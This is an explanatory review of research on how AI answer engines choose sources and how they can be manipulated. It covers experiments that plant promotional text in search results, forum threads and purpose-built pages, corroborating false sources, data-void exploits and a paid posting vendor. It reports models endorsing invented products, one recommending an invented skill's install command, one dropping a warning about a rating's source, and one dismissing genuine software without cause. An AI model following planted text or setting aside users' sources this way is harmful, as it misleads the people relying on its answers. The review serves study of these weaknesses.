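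Once ChatGPT has its list of pages, their rank matters more than their content in determining which ones it cites. Rank alone explained 26.8% of the choice. Adding every page property and how well the page matched the question and ChatGPT's searches raised this only to 32.5%. At equal rank, a brand's own page had 1.71 times the odds of being cited, while a comparison page had 0.34 times and a Reddit thread 0.30 times. Longer pages were less likely to be cited, and pages with question-and-answer blocks were slightly less likely.

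Links from other websites, a traditional focus of SEO, affect which pages an engine retrieves but not which of those it cites. Pages with more incoming links got more citations, mostly from Gemini, but links made no significant difference among the pages that ChatGPT had already retrieved. The engines and Google often draw on the same websites but pick different pages from them. Google's top 50 results rarely included the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, but they did include the websites of 51% of those pages.

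Telling crawlers to stay away from a page does not reliably keep it out of the answers either. Of the pages ChatGPT cited, 7.1% had instructions telling OpenAI's search crawler not to access them, and 19.9% of the pages Gemini cited had such instructions for Google's crawler. The researchers read these instructions after the answers had appeared, so some publishers may have added them later.

### Changing searches and drifting citations

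Answer engines rewrite a user's question before searching, which makes it hard to tailor a page for retrieval. ChatGPT breaks the question into keyword-style searches, adds the current year to 23% of them, and often searches again for vendors it found in the first round. Gemini writes about three full sub-questions that stay closer to the original. The same page can therefore match one engine's searches but not the other's.

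Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed the consumer version of ChatGPT by recording the data it streams to the browser. They asked two fast models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, 80 questions 20 times each. Neither model searched for the user's exact words in any run where the searches were visible. For questions in Chinese, the models searched only in English in more than two thirds of runs, which puts Chinese-language publishers at a disadvantage before the engine compares any pages.

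With GPT-5.5, 44.5% of candidate pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and 7.7% appeared in at least 14. Pages that appeared in more runs were also more likely to be cited. When a cited page was compared with an uncited page for the same question, the cited page had appeared in more of the other runs about 65% of the time, versus 50% expected by chance. The effect is modest, but it supports Chen and Koudas's account with data from the product that people use.

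The pages an engine cites also change over weeks. Chen and Koudas ran their replay after the 90-day collection ended, and it explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days but only 14% from the first two weeks. The two figures would have been similar if each page had kept its place in the engine's retrieval. A publisher who rewrites a page and sees its citations rise a month later therefore can't tell whether the rewrite caused the rise without comparing the page with similar, unchanged ones.

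Some of the drift comes from a preference for recent pages. Within a website, ChatGPT and Gemini cited older pages somewhat less often. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four Chinese platforms. The number of cited pages halved with roughly every 39 days of age for questions about fast-changing subjects, and with every 68 days for other questions. Engines may stop citing an accurate test report just because it is a few months old.

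### Brands that the model already knows

An engine can name a brand that appears in none of the text it retrieved. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen and colleagues found that 16% of the entries in GPT-4o's rankings were absent from the retrieved extracts. For questions about SUVs, this was true of 6% of Toyota's entries and 73% of Infiniti's.

A model's prior knowledge of a brand can also hurt that brand. Chen and Koudas wrote product profiles of similar length and gave the models five at a time, each with an excerpt from a third-party page. They hid or revealed the brand names while keeping every fact the same. With ChatGPT's model, revealing the names moved products into or out of the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating an identical prompt did. With Gemini's model, it was 3.3 times as much. ChatGPT's model put the cable company Spectrum in its top three 33 percentage points less often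 when the names were shown, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. In another version, they told the models that the names were random and carried no information. ChatGPT's model still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

The publishers' names mattered much less, at 1.3 and 1.6 times the ordinary variation. This suggests that once a page reaches the model, a claim from an obscure website carries nearly as much weight as the same claim from a well-known one, which is bad for reliability. The experiment used small models and prepared inputs, so larger models may be better at telling sources apart.

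Little-known vendors depend far more on what the search finds. Without searching, ChatGPT's model named the tracked proposal-software vendors for only 2% to 16% of questions, compared with 61% to 72% for the large internet providers. When ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were 39.7 times as high for proposal software and 4.2 times as high for internet providers. One good review can therefore put an honest small firm in the answer, but a dishonest firm could presumably get the same benefit from one planted page. It is harder to add an established brand to answers, or remove it from them, by editing web pages.

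### The preference for third-party coverage

Two earlier papers from the same group at the University of Toronto examined what kinds of website engines cite. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang, Chen and Koudas, 2025) sorted citations into brands' own websites, social platforms such as Reddit and YouTube, and "earned" media (independent reviews and news). It compared Google with a search-enabled GPT model on the same requests for rankings. For cars in the United States, 81.9% of GPT's citations went to earned media, compared with 45.1% of Google's results. For software, the figures were 72.7% and 45.4%. GPT almost never cited social platforms.

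The pattern depends on the engine and the question. For well-known brands, earned media supplied 93.5% of ChatGPT's citations but 63.4% of Gemini's, and 23.8% of Perplexity's citations came from social platforms. Chen and colleagues separated questions about consumer electronics by purpose. The AI systems relied mostly on earned media when users were comparing products, but brands' own websites supplied between 52% and 68% of citations when users wanted to buy a particular product.

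Chen and Koudas found that third-party websites received 75.0% of citations in the internet market. At equal rank, however, ChatGPT was more likely to cite a brand's own page, so the imbalance must arise earlier, when the engine retrieves pages. It may partly reflect how many third-party sites there are to find, since the collection contained 7,186 third-party domains and only 233 that belonged to the client and its competitors. The comparison with Google is better evidence that engines prefer third-party sites, because both systems could draw on the same web. But it used older models, and the GPT model that Chen and Chen compared with Google also labelled the websites.

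Chen and Chen advised companies to seek independent coverage and to add structured data "with extreme rigor". The advice about coverage fits the later results, particularly for small vendors, but the within-website comparison does not support the advice about structured data.

### A vendor's study of brand visibility

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 102,025 answers from five engines between March and May 2026. The answers were about 102 of the brands tracked by Ranqo, a company Kumar co-founded that sells a service for tracking brands in AI answers. When a question named no brand, global brands such as Nike appeared in 73% of answers on their first day of tracking, established mid-sized brands in 44% and small brands in 11%.

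Kumar holds equity in Ranqo, has not released the data or code, and drew the sample from brands on the company's own platform. The method also partly produces the ladder, because Kumar assigned brands to levels by their Wikipedia articles, press coverage and funding, which all indicate how much has already been written about them online. Kumar acknowledges this and describes the ladder as measuring the size of an expected effect. ChatGPT and Claude also searched the web only once a week for each brand and otherwise answered from memory, so the figures mix retrieved and remembered mentions. The figures are still consistent with Chen and Koudas's findings on known and unknown brands.

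Only 2.9% of the 149,912 citations led to the tracked brand's own website, while 75.2% led to the websites of other companies, including competitors. Ranked "best of" lists, on any kind of website, received about 21% of all citations. A third-party page may therefore not be independent. For example, an engine may cite a list of the best software tools written by a firm that sells one. Similarly, 46.7% of citations in Chen and Koudas's proposal-software data went to competitors' websites. Kumar counted only answers that mentioned the tracked brand, so the 75.2% does not describe AI answers in general.

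Kumar also found that brand mentions were much steadier than citations. For 77.5% of combinations of brand, question and engine, the brand appeared either every time or never, and in most of these it never appeared. Kumar explicitly does not claim that following Ranqo's recommendations raises visibility.

### What this leaves of the laboratory gains

Chen and Koudas also have a commercial connection, though a less direct one. They thank ktau.ai for help with the data, and the questions were written for organisations that use the monitoring platform through which the data was collected. G2's *Ktau Reviews & Product Details* lists Ktau as a product with free and "Plus" plans. Their conclusion that companies should monitor citations over time suits such a product, but their finding that popular optimization tricks don't work is less obviously good for business, and they have released their data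 and code.

A more serious limit is that the researchers used small models and reached them through programming interfaces. Jiang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's interface represents the consumer product. Even after 20 runs per question, the interface listed only 22.5% of the pages that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5.5, and 38.1% of the websites it cited. Adding Google's results raised these shares to 26.2% and 48.7%. The consumer product also ran about 1.5 searches per answer, compared with four in Chen and Koudas's replay. Retrieval is probably important in the consumer product too, but the 32% figure may not hold there. All the questions were in English and about commercial subjects in the United States, so the results may be a poor guide to how engines choose sources on medicine or politics.

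These results are compatible with the laboratory gain of up to 40%, because the two studies measured different things. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates an engine's choice of sources from how much each cited page contributes to the answer. The laboratory score combines the two, while Chen and Koudas counted citations. A rewrite that earned a page a longer passage in the same number of answers would therefore raise its laboratory score but not its citation count. Chen and Koudas also did not measure quotations or statistics, the most effective additions in the 2023 benchmark. The closest property they measured, the number of links to other websites, made no significant difference.

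The field data limit the range of answers to which a laboratory gain can apply, because the engine must first retrieve the page. They support only one kind of writing, a passage that answers the question people ask, which resembles the advice that Bagga and colleagues' automatic optimizer produced. That agreement between two very different methods is encouraging, but the field evidence consists of associations, since nobody in these studies changed a live page to see what would happen. A direct test would rewrite a random half of a website's pages, leave the rest unchanged, and track both halves in the engines' searches for several weeks.

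## Simulated poisoning of pages that research agents already use

Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean planting misleading text in material that an AI system will read. Poisoning a live web page would show directly how the edit changes an engine's answers, but it would also mislead real readers. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, avoided this by letting AI agents run real Google searches and altering the results before the agents received them.

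A deep-research agent, such as those offered by ChatGPT and Gemini, runs many searches on one question and writes a long report with sources. A manipulator can't predict those searches, but Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech argue that they don't need to. If dozens of differently worded questions about a topic lead an agent to the same forum thread, a single comment there could affect all the resulting reports.

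### How often the same editable pages return

The researchers chose topics that people often look up on forums and where manipulation could be lucrative or harmful. A language model rephrased each starting question ten times, and the researchers took 176 questions on 11 topics from the resulting 4,334. The topics include the best antivirus software, cancelling a contract with the cable company Comcast, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. Because the selection favours topics with a lot of user-generated content, the results don't represent web questions in general.

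They put these questions to three open-code agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. STORM simulates conversations from several perspectives and retrieved 28.4 different pages per question. Co-STORM stages a discussion among several AI agents and retrieved 12.5. OmniThink builds a branching map of the subject and retrieved 5.9. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from eight platforms for user-generated content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those pages for every agent.

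Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions on the same topic. Each agent had recurring user-generated pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics. STORM had 163 of them, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Two questions is a low threshold, since a page retrieved for only two of the 33 Comcast questions would be a poor target. But some pages were retrieved far more often, such as a video comparing two vacuum cleaners, which OmniThink retrieved for all 11 versions of the question about that comparison.

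The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 about cancelling Comcast, while the three agents together found only one about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those results. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, so an edit to one of these could affect both agents.

Not all user-generated pages can be edited by anyone, though. Anyone can try to edit a Wikipedia article or reply to a Reddit thread. On YouTube or the blogging site Medium, which Zhang and colleagues count as user-generated, a stranger can comment but cannot change someone else's video description or post.

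### From exposure to mention

For each agent and topic, the researchers targeted the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in unaltered runs. Whenever a search returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search extract, which is normally about 25 words long. Otherwise, the agent received nothing false. The main advance on the laboratory experiments with fixed sources is that the agent had to find the page through its own searches.

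The researchers recorded citations of the altered page, mentions of the invented name, and exposure, which means that the agent's searches returned the altered page. No report mentioned the name without exposure, so the overall rate is a simple product:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

For Co-STORM, about 61 out of 100 questions led to the altered page, and about 31 of those produced a report that named the invented product (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). In the other 30, the agent had the planted text but left the name out.

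| Agent | Exposure | Citation, all runs | Mention after exposure | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper emphasises the range of 38% to 51%, which covers only runs with exposure. A manipulator would care more about the last column, where the range is 22% to 37%. Triedman gave Indicator, an outlet that covers digital investigations, a similar range of 20% to 40%, and put the cost of a test run at two cents.

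Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, because it adds every extract its searches return to the notes it writes from. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to each section of its report, which removed some of the planted text. Zhang and colleagues call Co-STORM the most susceptible agent, which is true for runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, however, STORM named the invented product more often, because its broader research retrieved the altered page more often.

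The paper identifies exposure as the bottleneck, which is right for Co-STORM's citations but not for its mentions of the product. If Co-STORM had retrieved the altered page every time, its mention rate would have risen to 50.6%. If it had instead named the product every time it retrieved the page, the rate would have risen to 60.6%. The same holds for the other two agents, so all three lost more mentions when writing the report than when searching.

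Adding the text to three pages instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Adding it to every retrieved page of one forum, as if a manipulator had posted throughout it, raised STORM's rate to 51.4%, but OmniThink's was only 20.0%.

### Differences between topics

An invented roadside-assistance company was easier to promote than an invented cryptocurrency. After exposure to the poisoned pages, the company appeared in all of STORM's reports, 67% of Co-STORM's and 45% of OmniThink's. The cryptocurrency appeared in none of STORM's, 30% of Co-STORM's and 22% of OmniThink's. For antivirus software, the rates were 60% for STORM, 50% for Co-STORM and 20% for OmniThink. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar roadside-assistance company fits naturally into a list of local services, while the model treats an unknown currency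 with more caution.

These percentages are rough because most topics had only 11 questions, and not all of them led to exposure. It is also unclear why OmniThink had no exposure for the vacuum-cleaner comparison, since searches in the unaltered runs had returned the same video for all 11 questions.

### Longer texts and whole threads

The researchers varied the length of the planted text for the Comcast questions. Co-STORM mentioned the invented service after 15% of exposures when the text had about eight words, and after all of them when it had 21. STORM's rate rose from 43% to 89%, while OmniThink's stayed between 25% and 50% with no clear pattern. Even the shortest text was usually enough for a citation. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman explains that a short text is especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the question.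 The researchers did not test that explanation separately, but it fits Chen and Koudas's finding that pages with a closely matching paragraph get more citations.

The rates are also unstable. With about 13 words, Co-STORM mentioned the service after 72% of exposures in this test, but after only 41% in the main experiment, which used the same topic and about the same length. Differences in wording or ordinary variation between runs could explain the gap, and either would make a result for a single topic unreliable.

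In the main experiment, the planted words made up about a third of the altered extract. To test whether they would have less effect in a whole page, the researchers took full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of each. They altered three pages per topic, so the results are best compared with the three-page version of the extract test.

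| Agent | Mention after exposure: extract | Mention after exposure: full thread | Mention, all runs: extract | Mention, all runs: full thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Zhang and colleagues instead compare the full-thread results with the one-page extract test, and therefore find almost no dilution for Co-STORM. On the fairer comparison, the mention rate after exposure fell by 9 to 12 points for every agent. That is still a modest fall, given that the planted text was at most 4% of what the agent retrieved.

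The full-thread figures are probably the better guide to what one comment could achieve, because the extract test assumes that Google would choose the new comment for its short extract, which a commenter does not control. The full-thread test doesn't need this assumption, and it puts the text in the least favourable position. Its overall rate is between 18% and 31%, for topics chosen because forums matter to them.

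### Questions about supplements

Moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking have said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments plant posts there to reach AI chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Similar reports appeared after Zhang and colleagues wrote the first draft of their paper, and they then ran a further test on 460 questions adapted from posts in supplement forums. They kept only questions about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence, so many of the topics are data voids. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist.

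Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), cited it for 97 and named the invented compound in 46 reports (10% of the total). When it retrieved the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. The overall rate was a third of that in the main experiment because the questions were more varied and led to the altered pages less often. Manipulating a broad subject therefore requires planting text on many more pages than manipulating a narrow one.

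The researchers searched the reports for the invented name, so their count of mentions would include any report that warned against the compound rather than recommending it. Their published example says only that some users had switched to the compound and had better results, though a reader could easily take that as advice.

### What commercial agents cite

Zhang and colleagues could not alter the search results that reach commercial agents and considered it unethical to publish false text on the live web, so they gave the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research and examined only the citations. User-generated pages accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%).

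Gemini cited about 29 pages per report, of which three to four on average were user-generated. In every topic, it cited some of these user-generated pages for more than one question, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's internet service for 19 questions. The premise that the same pages recur across questions therefore holds for at least one commercial product. However, almost a third of Gemini's citations of user-generated pages led to YouTube, where a stranger can add only a comment to a page.

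OpenAI's low figure is harder to interpret because its agent may rarely retrieve forum pages, may reject them, or may use them without citing them, and the citations don't show which. The test also used o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since replaced. 404 Media's article describes the research as showing that short texts can manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the experiment didn't attack either of them.

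### Newer models

The open agents all relied on GPT-4o mini, so a newer model might ignore the planted text. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models with a framework called SearchGEO. Each model answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and could search for help. The researchers replaced one or three of the ten results in stored Google pages with false ones. A language model then judged whether the final answer recommended the product or service that the false results promoted, which is a stricter test than checking whether the answer mentioned its name.

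Averaged over six kinds of false content, the success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The mean across the models was 13.4%. Hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time, whereas a set of three false sources that cited one another succeeded 37.2% of the time. When the false sources appeared to agree independently, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or changing its position among the results had little effect. A manipulator would therefore gain more from a forum post, a news item and an official-looking page than from three copies of one comment.

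A model that scores low on this test may still be vulnerable elsewhere. SearchGEO also included ten requests for "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent a new ability. When the results contained three false sources, GPT-5.4 mini recommended an invented skill and supplied the installation command all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also dismissed the genuine software or its skills in eight of ten tests without false sources.

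Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, found considerably higher rates in still newer models. They built a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages, added 770 false ones about invented brands, and let ten models search it and open pages. After exposure, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 30% of cases when the false pages merely asserted its merits and in 52% when they added apparent corroboration. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 33% and 47%. These rates are higher partly because they exclude runs without exposure and count weak endorsements such as "worth considering". Even so, GPT-4o mini's age does not fully explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Under standard instructions, the ten models looked for independent evidence about the brand and opened a new page without planted text in only about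 2% of the runs with exposure.

### Commands and claims

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of edit work once a model has the page. They saved the pages that two Claude models retrieved for four travel and restaurant questions. They then gave the model the same sources in the same order, with one page edited to try to move a real business to the top of the recommendations. An AI attacker had 20 attempts at each of up to 23 editing techniques, using the model's ranking as feedback.

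The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials but in none of 160 runs with unedited pages, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers repeated the successful edits in new sessions, the business again came first in 94% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58% of runs with the larger Claude Sonnet 5. However, all the trials come from eight combinations of question and model. Only 10% of the trials succeeded at the first attempt, so someone who posts once and cannot observe the result would do much worse.

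False claims in ordinary-looking text reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible commands to the model. SearchGEO's results and Wu and colleagues' earlier comparisons show the same pattern. For these models, false evidence is a more serious problem than visible commands. In one of SIREN's examples, Claude Sonnet 5 attributed an invented rating to the business's own marketing when the business ranked second, but stated the rating as fact when it ranked first, so the reader lost the warning about where the rating came from.

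### What the simulations assume

All these experiments skip some of the work that a real manipulator would have to do. SIREN starts after retrieval, and SearchGEO assumes that the false pages have already reached Google's top ten. Zhang and colleagues assume less, but they chose their target pages from the agents' own logs, whereas an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary Google searches. They also showed 80% of the questions in each topic to the language model that wrote their planted texts.

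A real comment must also stay online until a search engine has indexed it. The researchers did not measure how long that takes or how many comments moderators would remove first. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has systems to detect coordinated manipulation. Zhang replies that a moderator can hardly tell a planted restaurant tip from a sincere one, and the detection filters the researchers tried did little better.

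## Live experiments that publish invented claims

The simulations altered an agent's search results, so their false text never had to get past a moderator, enter a search index or compete with real pages. Two studies from October 2026 tested these steps too, by publishing invented claims on the real web and then asking commercial engines about them. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted articles on sites open to ordinary account holders. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, put pages on websites they controlled. Both groups tried to choose harmless subjects, such as a keyboard that doesn't exist.

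### Which sites engines cite, and who can post on them

Liu and colleagues first needed to decide where to post, so in March 2026 they asked ten engines 120 questions, about half in English and half in Chinese. Four of the engines mainly serve the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) and six mainly serve the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok gave 52 citations per question, 36% of the total, while Qwen gave fewer than seven, so the figures for individual engines are more informative than the totals.

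Some engines rely heavily on a few sites. Wenxin's twenty most cited domains received 70.8% of its citations, while DeepSeek's received 20.5%. ChatGPT's most cited domain, Wikipedia, accounted for 3.2% of its links. Ownership explains part of the concentration. Wenxin belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, and 24.4% of its citations led to Baidu's own sites, 13.7 times those sites' share of the other engines' citations. Doubao favoured the sites of its owner, ByteDance, almost as strongly. The most cited sites also differ between engines. On average, only a fifth of the domains on two engines' combined top-twenty lists appeared on both, so a manipulator who wants to reach several engines has to choose sites for each.

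Between six and ten of each engine's ten most cited domains let ordinary users publish, though a cited page on one of them, such as a YouTube video, may still come from a broadcaster. To find out how hard posting is, the researchers tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and submit up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Eighteen platforms reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

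Reddit was the most cited site on both Grok and Google's AI search, but it was one of the harder platforms to publish on. It restricts accounts that have not yet earned points from other users, and its communities are strict about deleting posts. Liu and colleagues did not use it in their publishing experiments, so their results provide little evidence about Reddit, which supplied most of the user-generated pages in Zhang and colleagues' simulations.

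### Tracing a claim with markers

The web changes every day, so an answer that changes after somebody posts an article may have changed for another reason. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by writing markers into each article: invented phrases, identifiers and numbers that could have come from nowhere else. Before publishing, they asked all ten engines about the topic and calculated

PKD(t) = (number of engines that already state something specific about topic t) ÷ 10

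They required this "prior knowledge density" to be below 0.05. Just one engine out of ten would give 0.1, so no engine could have any prior knowledge of the topic. For subjects that people already discuss, they applied the same test to the markers instead.

In April 2026 they published 27 articles on three topics across nine platforms. The topics were an invented engineering concept for spacecraft fuel tanks, an opinion, backed by an invented statistic, on whether AI will replace junior programmers, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. They then asked every engine five questions about each topic daily for a week.

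Eight of the ten engines cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. Four of the eight were the English-web engines, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a report for the trade publication Search Engine Journal. The fastest engines cited an article within a day, and the slowest took more than five days.

### Two rates from the same answers

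Over the whole week, 176 of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles (17.5%) and 75 contained a marker (7.5%). Liu and colleagues also report much higher rates, calculated differently. For each combination of engine and topic, they count only the answers from the day of the first citation onwards, and they leave out combinations with no citations. This reduces the total from 1,004 answers to 375 but keeps all 176 that cited an article, so the citation rate rises to 47%.

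| Topic | Engines that cited it | Citation, after first citation | Marker, after first citation | Citation, whole week (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |

The estimates in the last column assume that the 1,004 answers were spread evenly across the three topics.

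A company deciding whether to pay for such posts needs the whole-week rate, the chance that an answer in the following week cites them. The rate after first citation measures how steadily an engine keeps citing an article it has already found. It can never be zero, because each count begins on a day with at least one citation. Yuanbao's rate for the invented concept is 100%, but this is based on only five answers, all from one day.

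The answer engines often cited the articles without repeating the invented claim. After it first cited the concept, Perplexity linked to the articles in 37.1% of its answers and never repeated a marker. ChatGPT linked to them in seven of 20 answers and repeated a marker in two. Doubao and Grok repeated markers far more often, in 65.7% and 53.3% of their answers respectively.

The opinion topic probably did worse because engines had plenty of real discussion to cite. The keyboard's result is harder to explain, since nobody had written about it either. Its questions were about which keyboard suits a purpose and whether to buy the invented one, so the searches presumably returned pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of novelty, competition and the kind of question, because all three changed together. Of the four English-web engines,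 only Perplexity cited anything on a topic other than the invented concept, and only on the opinion topic.

### Ten more inventions

The result for one invented concept could be a fluke, so the researchers repeated the test with ten others, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show. They published three articles on each, using the three platforms that had worked best, and collected 210 answers per topic over a week. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker. That is a lenient measure of success, but most topics did much better. Across all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker, compared with whole-week rates of 17.5% and 7.5% for the first concept.

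The one failure was a scented storage box, whose name the engines seem to have misread. DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics.

Markers were almost as common as citations in this test, but less than half as common in the first one. A likely reason is that an engine describing a bookstore that doesn't exist has only the planted details to use. The replication provides much stronger evidence for the finding about invented things, but no new evidence about subjects that other people have already written about.

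### The choice of site and the number of posts

Liu and colleagues also compared sites directly by writing five pairs of matching articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that engines often cite and the other on a site that engines rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. When the researchers added more posts to the rarely cited sites, the most successful site needed 20 posts before any engine used it. Forty posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves received no citations within a week.

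Posting more articles on a favoured site brought diminishing returns. On Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site, one article about an invented topic received 24 citations, two received 61, and 20 received 128. The topic differed for each quantity, which may explain part of the difference. An answer that links to several of the articles also appears to be counted several times. If so, the number of affected answers grew by less than the number of citations.

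The researchers deleted all 27 articles from the first test after day 11, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept on day 15, when observation ended. A false post may therefore still appear in AI answers after a site takes it down.

### A fourteen-dollar order

Companies can buy this kind of posting. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms that advertised GEO or closely related services, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique, posing as scientists who wanted attention for a recent publication. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated some of the invented details. No engine had produced those details before the purchase.

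The vendor used established accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Four of the posts appeared on Toutiao, a news platform where only accounts with at least 1,000 followers can publish. The researchers' tests with new accounts therefore understate what a firm with many old accounts can do. But this was a single order on a topic with no competition, and one engine responded. It shows that paying a vendor can influence an engine's answer, but not how often this works. Getting an engine to name a firm on a competitive topic, such as the best antivirus programs, is much harder.

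### How data voids arise

Nearly all of these successes took place in data voids. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for searches that turn up few or no results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd observe that most voids do no harm until something makes many people search for the same words. They describe five ways manipulators can find or create a void, and Guerra and colleagues built harmless versions of each.

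| Type | How the void arises | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for an event before reliable reports exist | Why small aircraft at an air show were red |
| Strategic new term | Somebody coins a phrase, publishes pages about it, then spreads it | An "index" of the gap between a party's votes and its power |
| Outdated term | Writers drop a term that people still search for | An old name for lawsuits over emotional harm, with a new meaning |
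| Fragmented concept | A different phrase for a familiar thing leads to separate material | A new name for two-factor authentication |
| Problematic query | Reliable sources have not addressed a loaded question | Whether governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside |

The original report was about search engines, and Guerra and colleagues argue that a data void is harder to notice in a written answer than in a ranked list. They also mention work that identifies data voids as the reason chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites, but this explanation is still disputed.

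A void is useful to a manipulator only if people search for it. Guerra and colleagues assume that people already do, as when a parent reads about an unfamiliar supplement in a forum and looks it up. Every question they asked contained the invented term or premise. They did not test whether a general question about supplements would lead to the same page, so their success rates apply only to people who already have the invented term or premise in mind.

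### One page for each void

The researchers made up 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and kept 56 after checking that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. For each one, they used ChatGPT to help write a single web page of 700 to 1,000 words. They put 20 of the pages on a domain more than six years old that Google already indexed, 21 on new websites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new websites that they left for search engines to discover.

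Twenty-five days after launch, the researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every void in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers. They used APIs to query Gemini and Sonar Pro. They counted an attempt as successful if the engine cited the page, repeated its content without a link, or listed the link without using the content.

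By this measure 156 answers (31.0%) were successes, and 144 of those were citations. Leaving out the undiscovered websites raises the rate to 42.3%. The overall figure thus depends on the mix of websites that the researchers happened to choose, and the separate rates are more useful:

| Website that hosted the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
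| New, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros most likely occurred because the pages were not retrieved. The researchers confirmed that Google had indexed the pages in the first two groups, but nothing alerted Google to the remaining pages.

Gemini used pages on the established domain twice as often as ChatGPT did, but pages on new websites only a third as often. These differences largely cancel out in the engines' averages, which lie between 30% and 33%, so Guerra and colleagues' conclusion that a user gains little by choosing a different engine is right only for the averages. Differences between topics cannot explain the pattern, because each row of the table compares the engines on the same pages. The researchers' statistical model could not have detected it, because the model has no term for combinations of engine and website.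 Gemini relies on Google Search, which may give more weight to a domain's history.

New websites did much better in Guerra and colleagues' experiment than the self-hosted blog did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where 40 posts produced nothing. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Liu and colleagues waited a week and wrote about real places that other pages also describe. Guerra and colleagues submitted their pages to Google, waited more than three weeks, and asked about claims that no other page made.

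Success also varied by type of void. Pages tied to a news event succeeded in about half of the answers, while pages for loaded questions succeeded in about a fifth. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the website and other factors. They suggest that engines favor recent material and that loaded wording may trigger a model's safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

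### Sceptical questions and warnings

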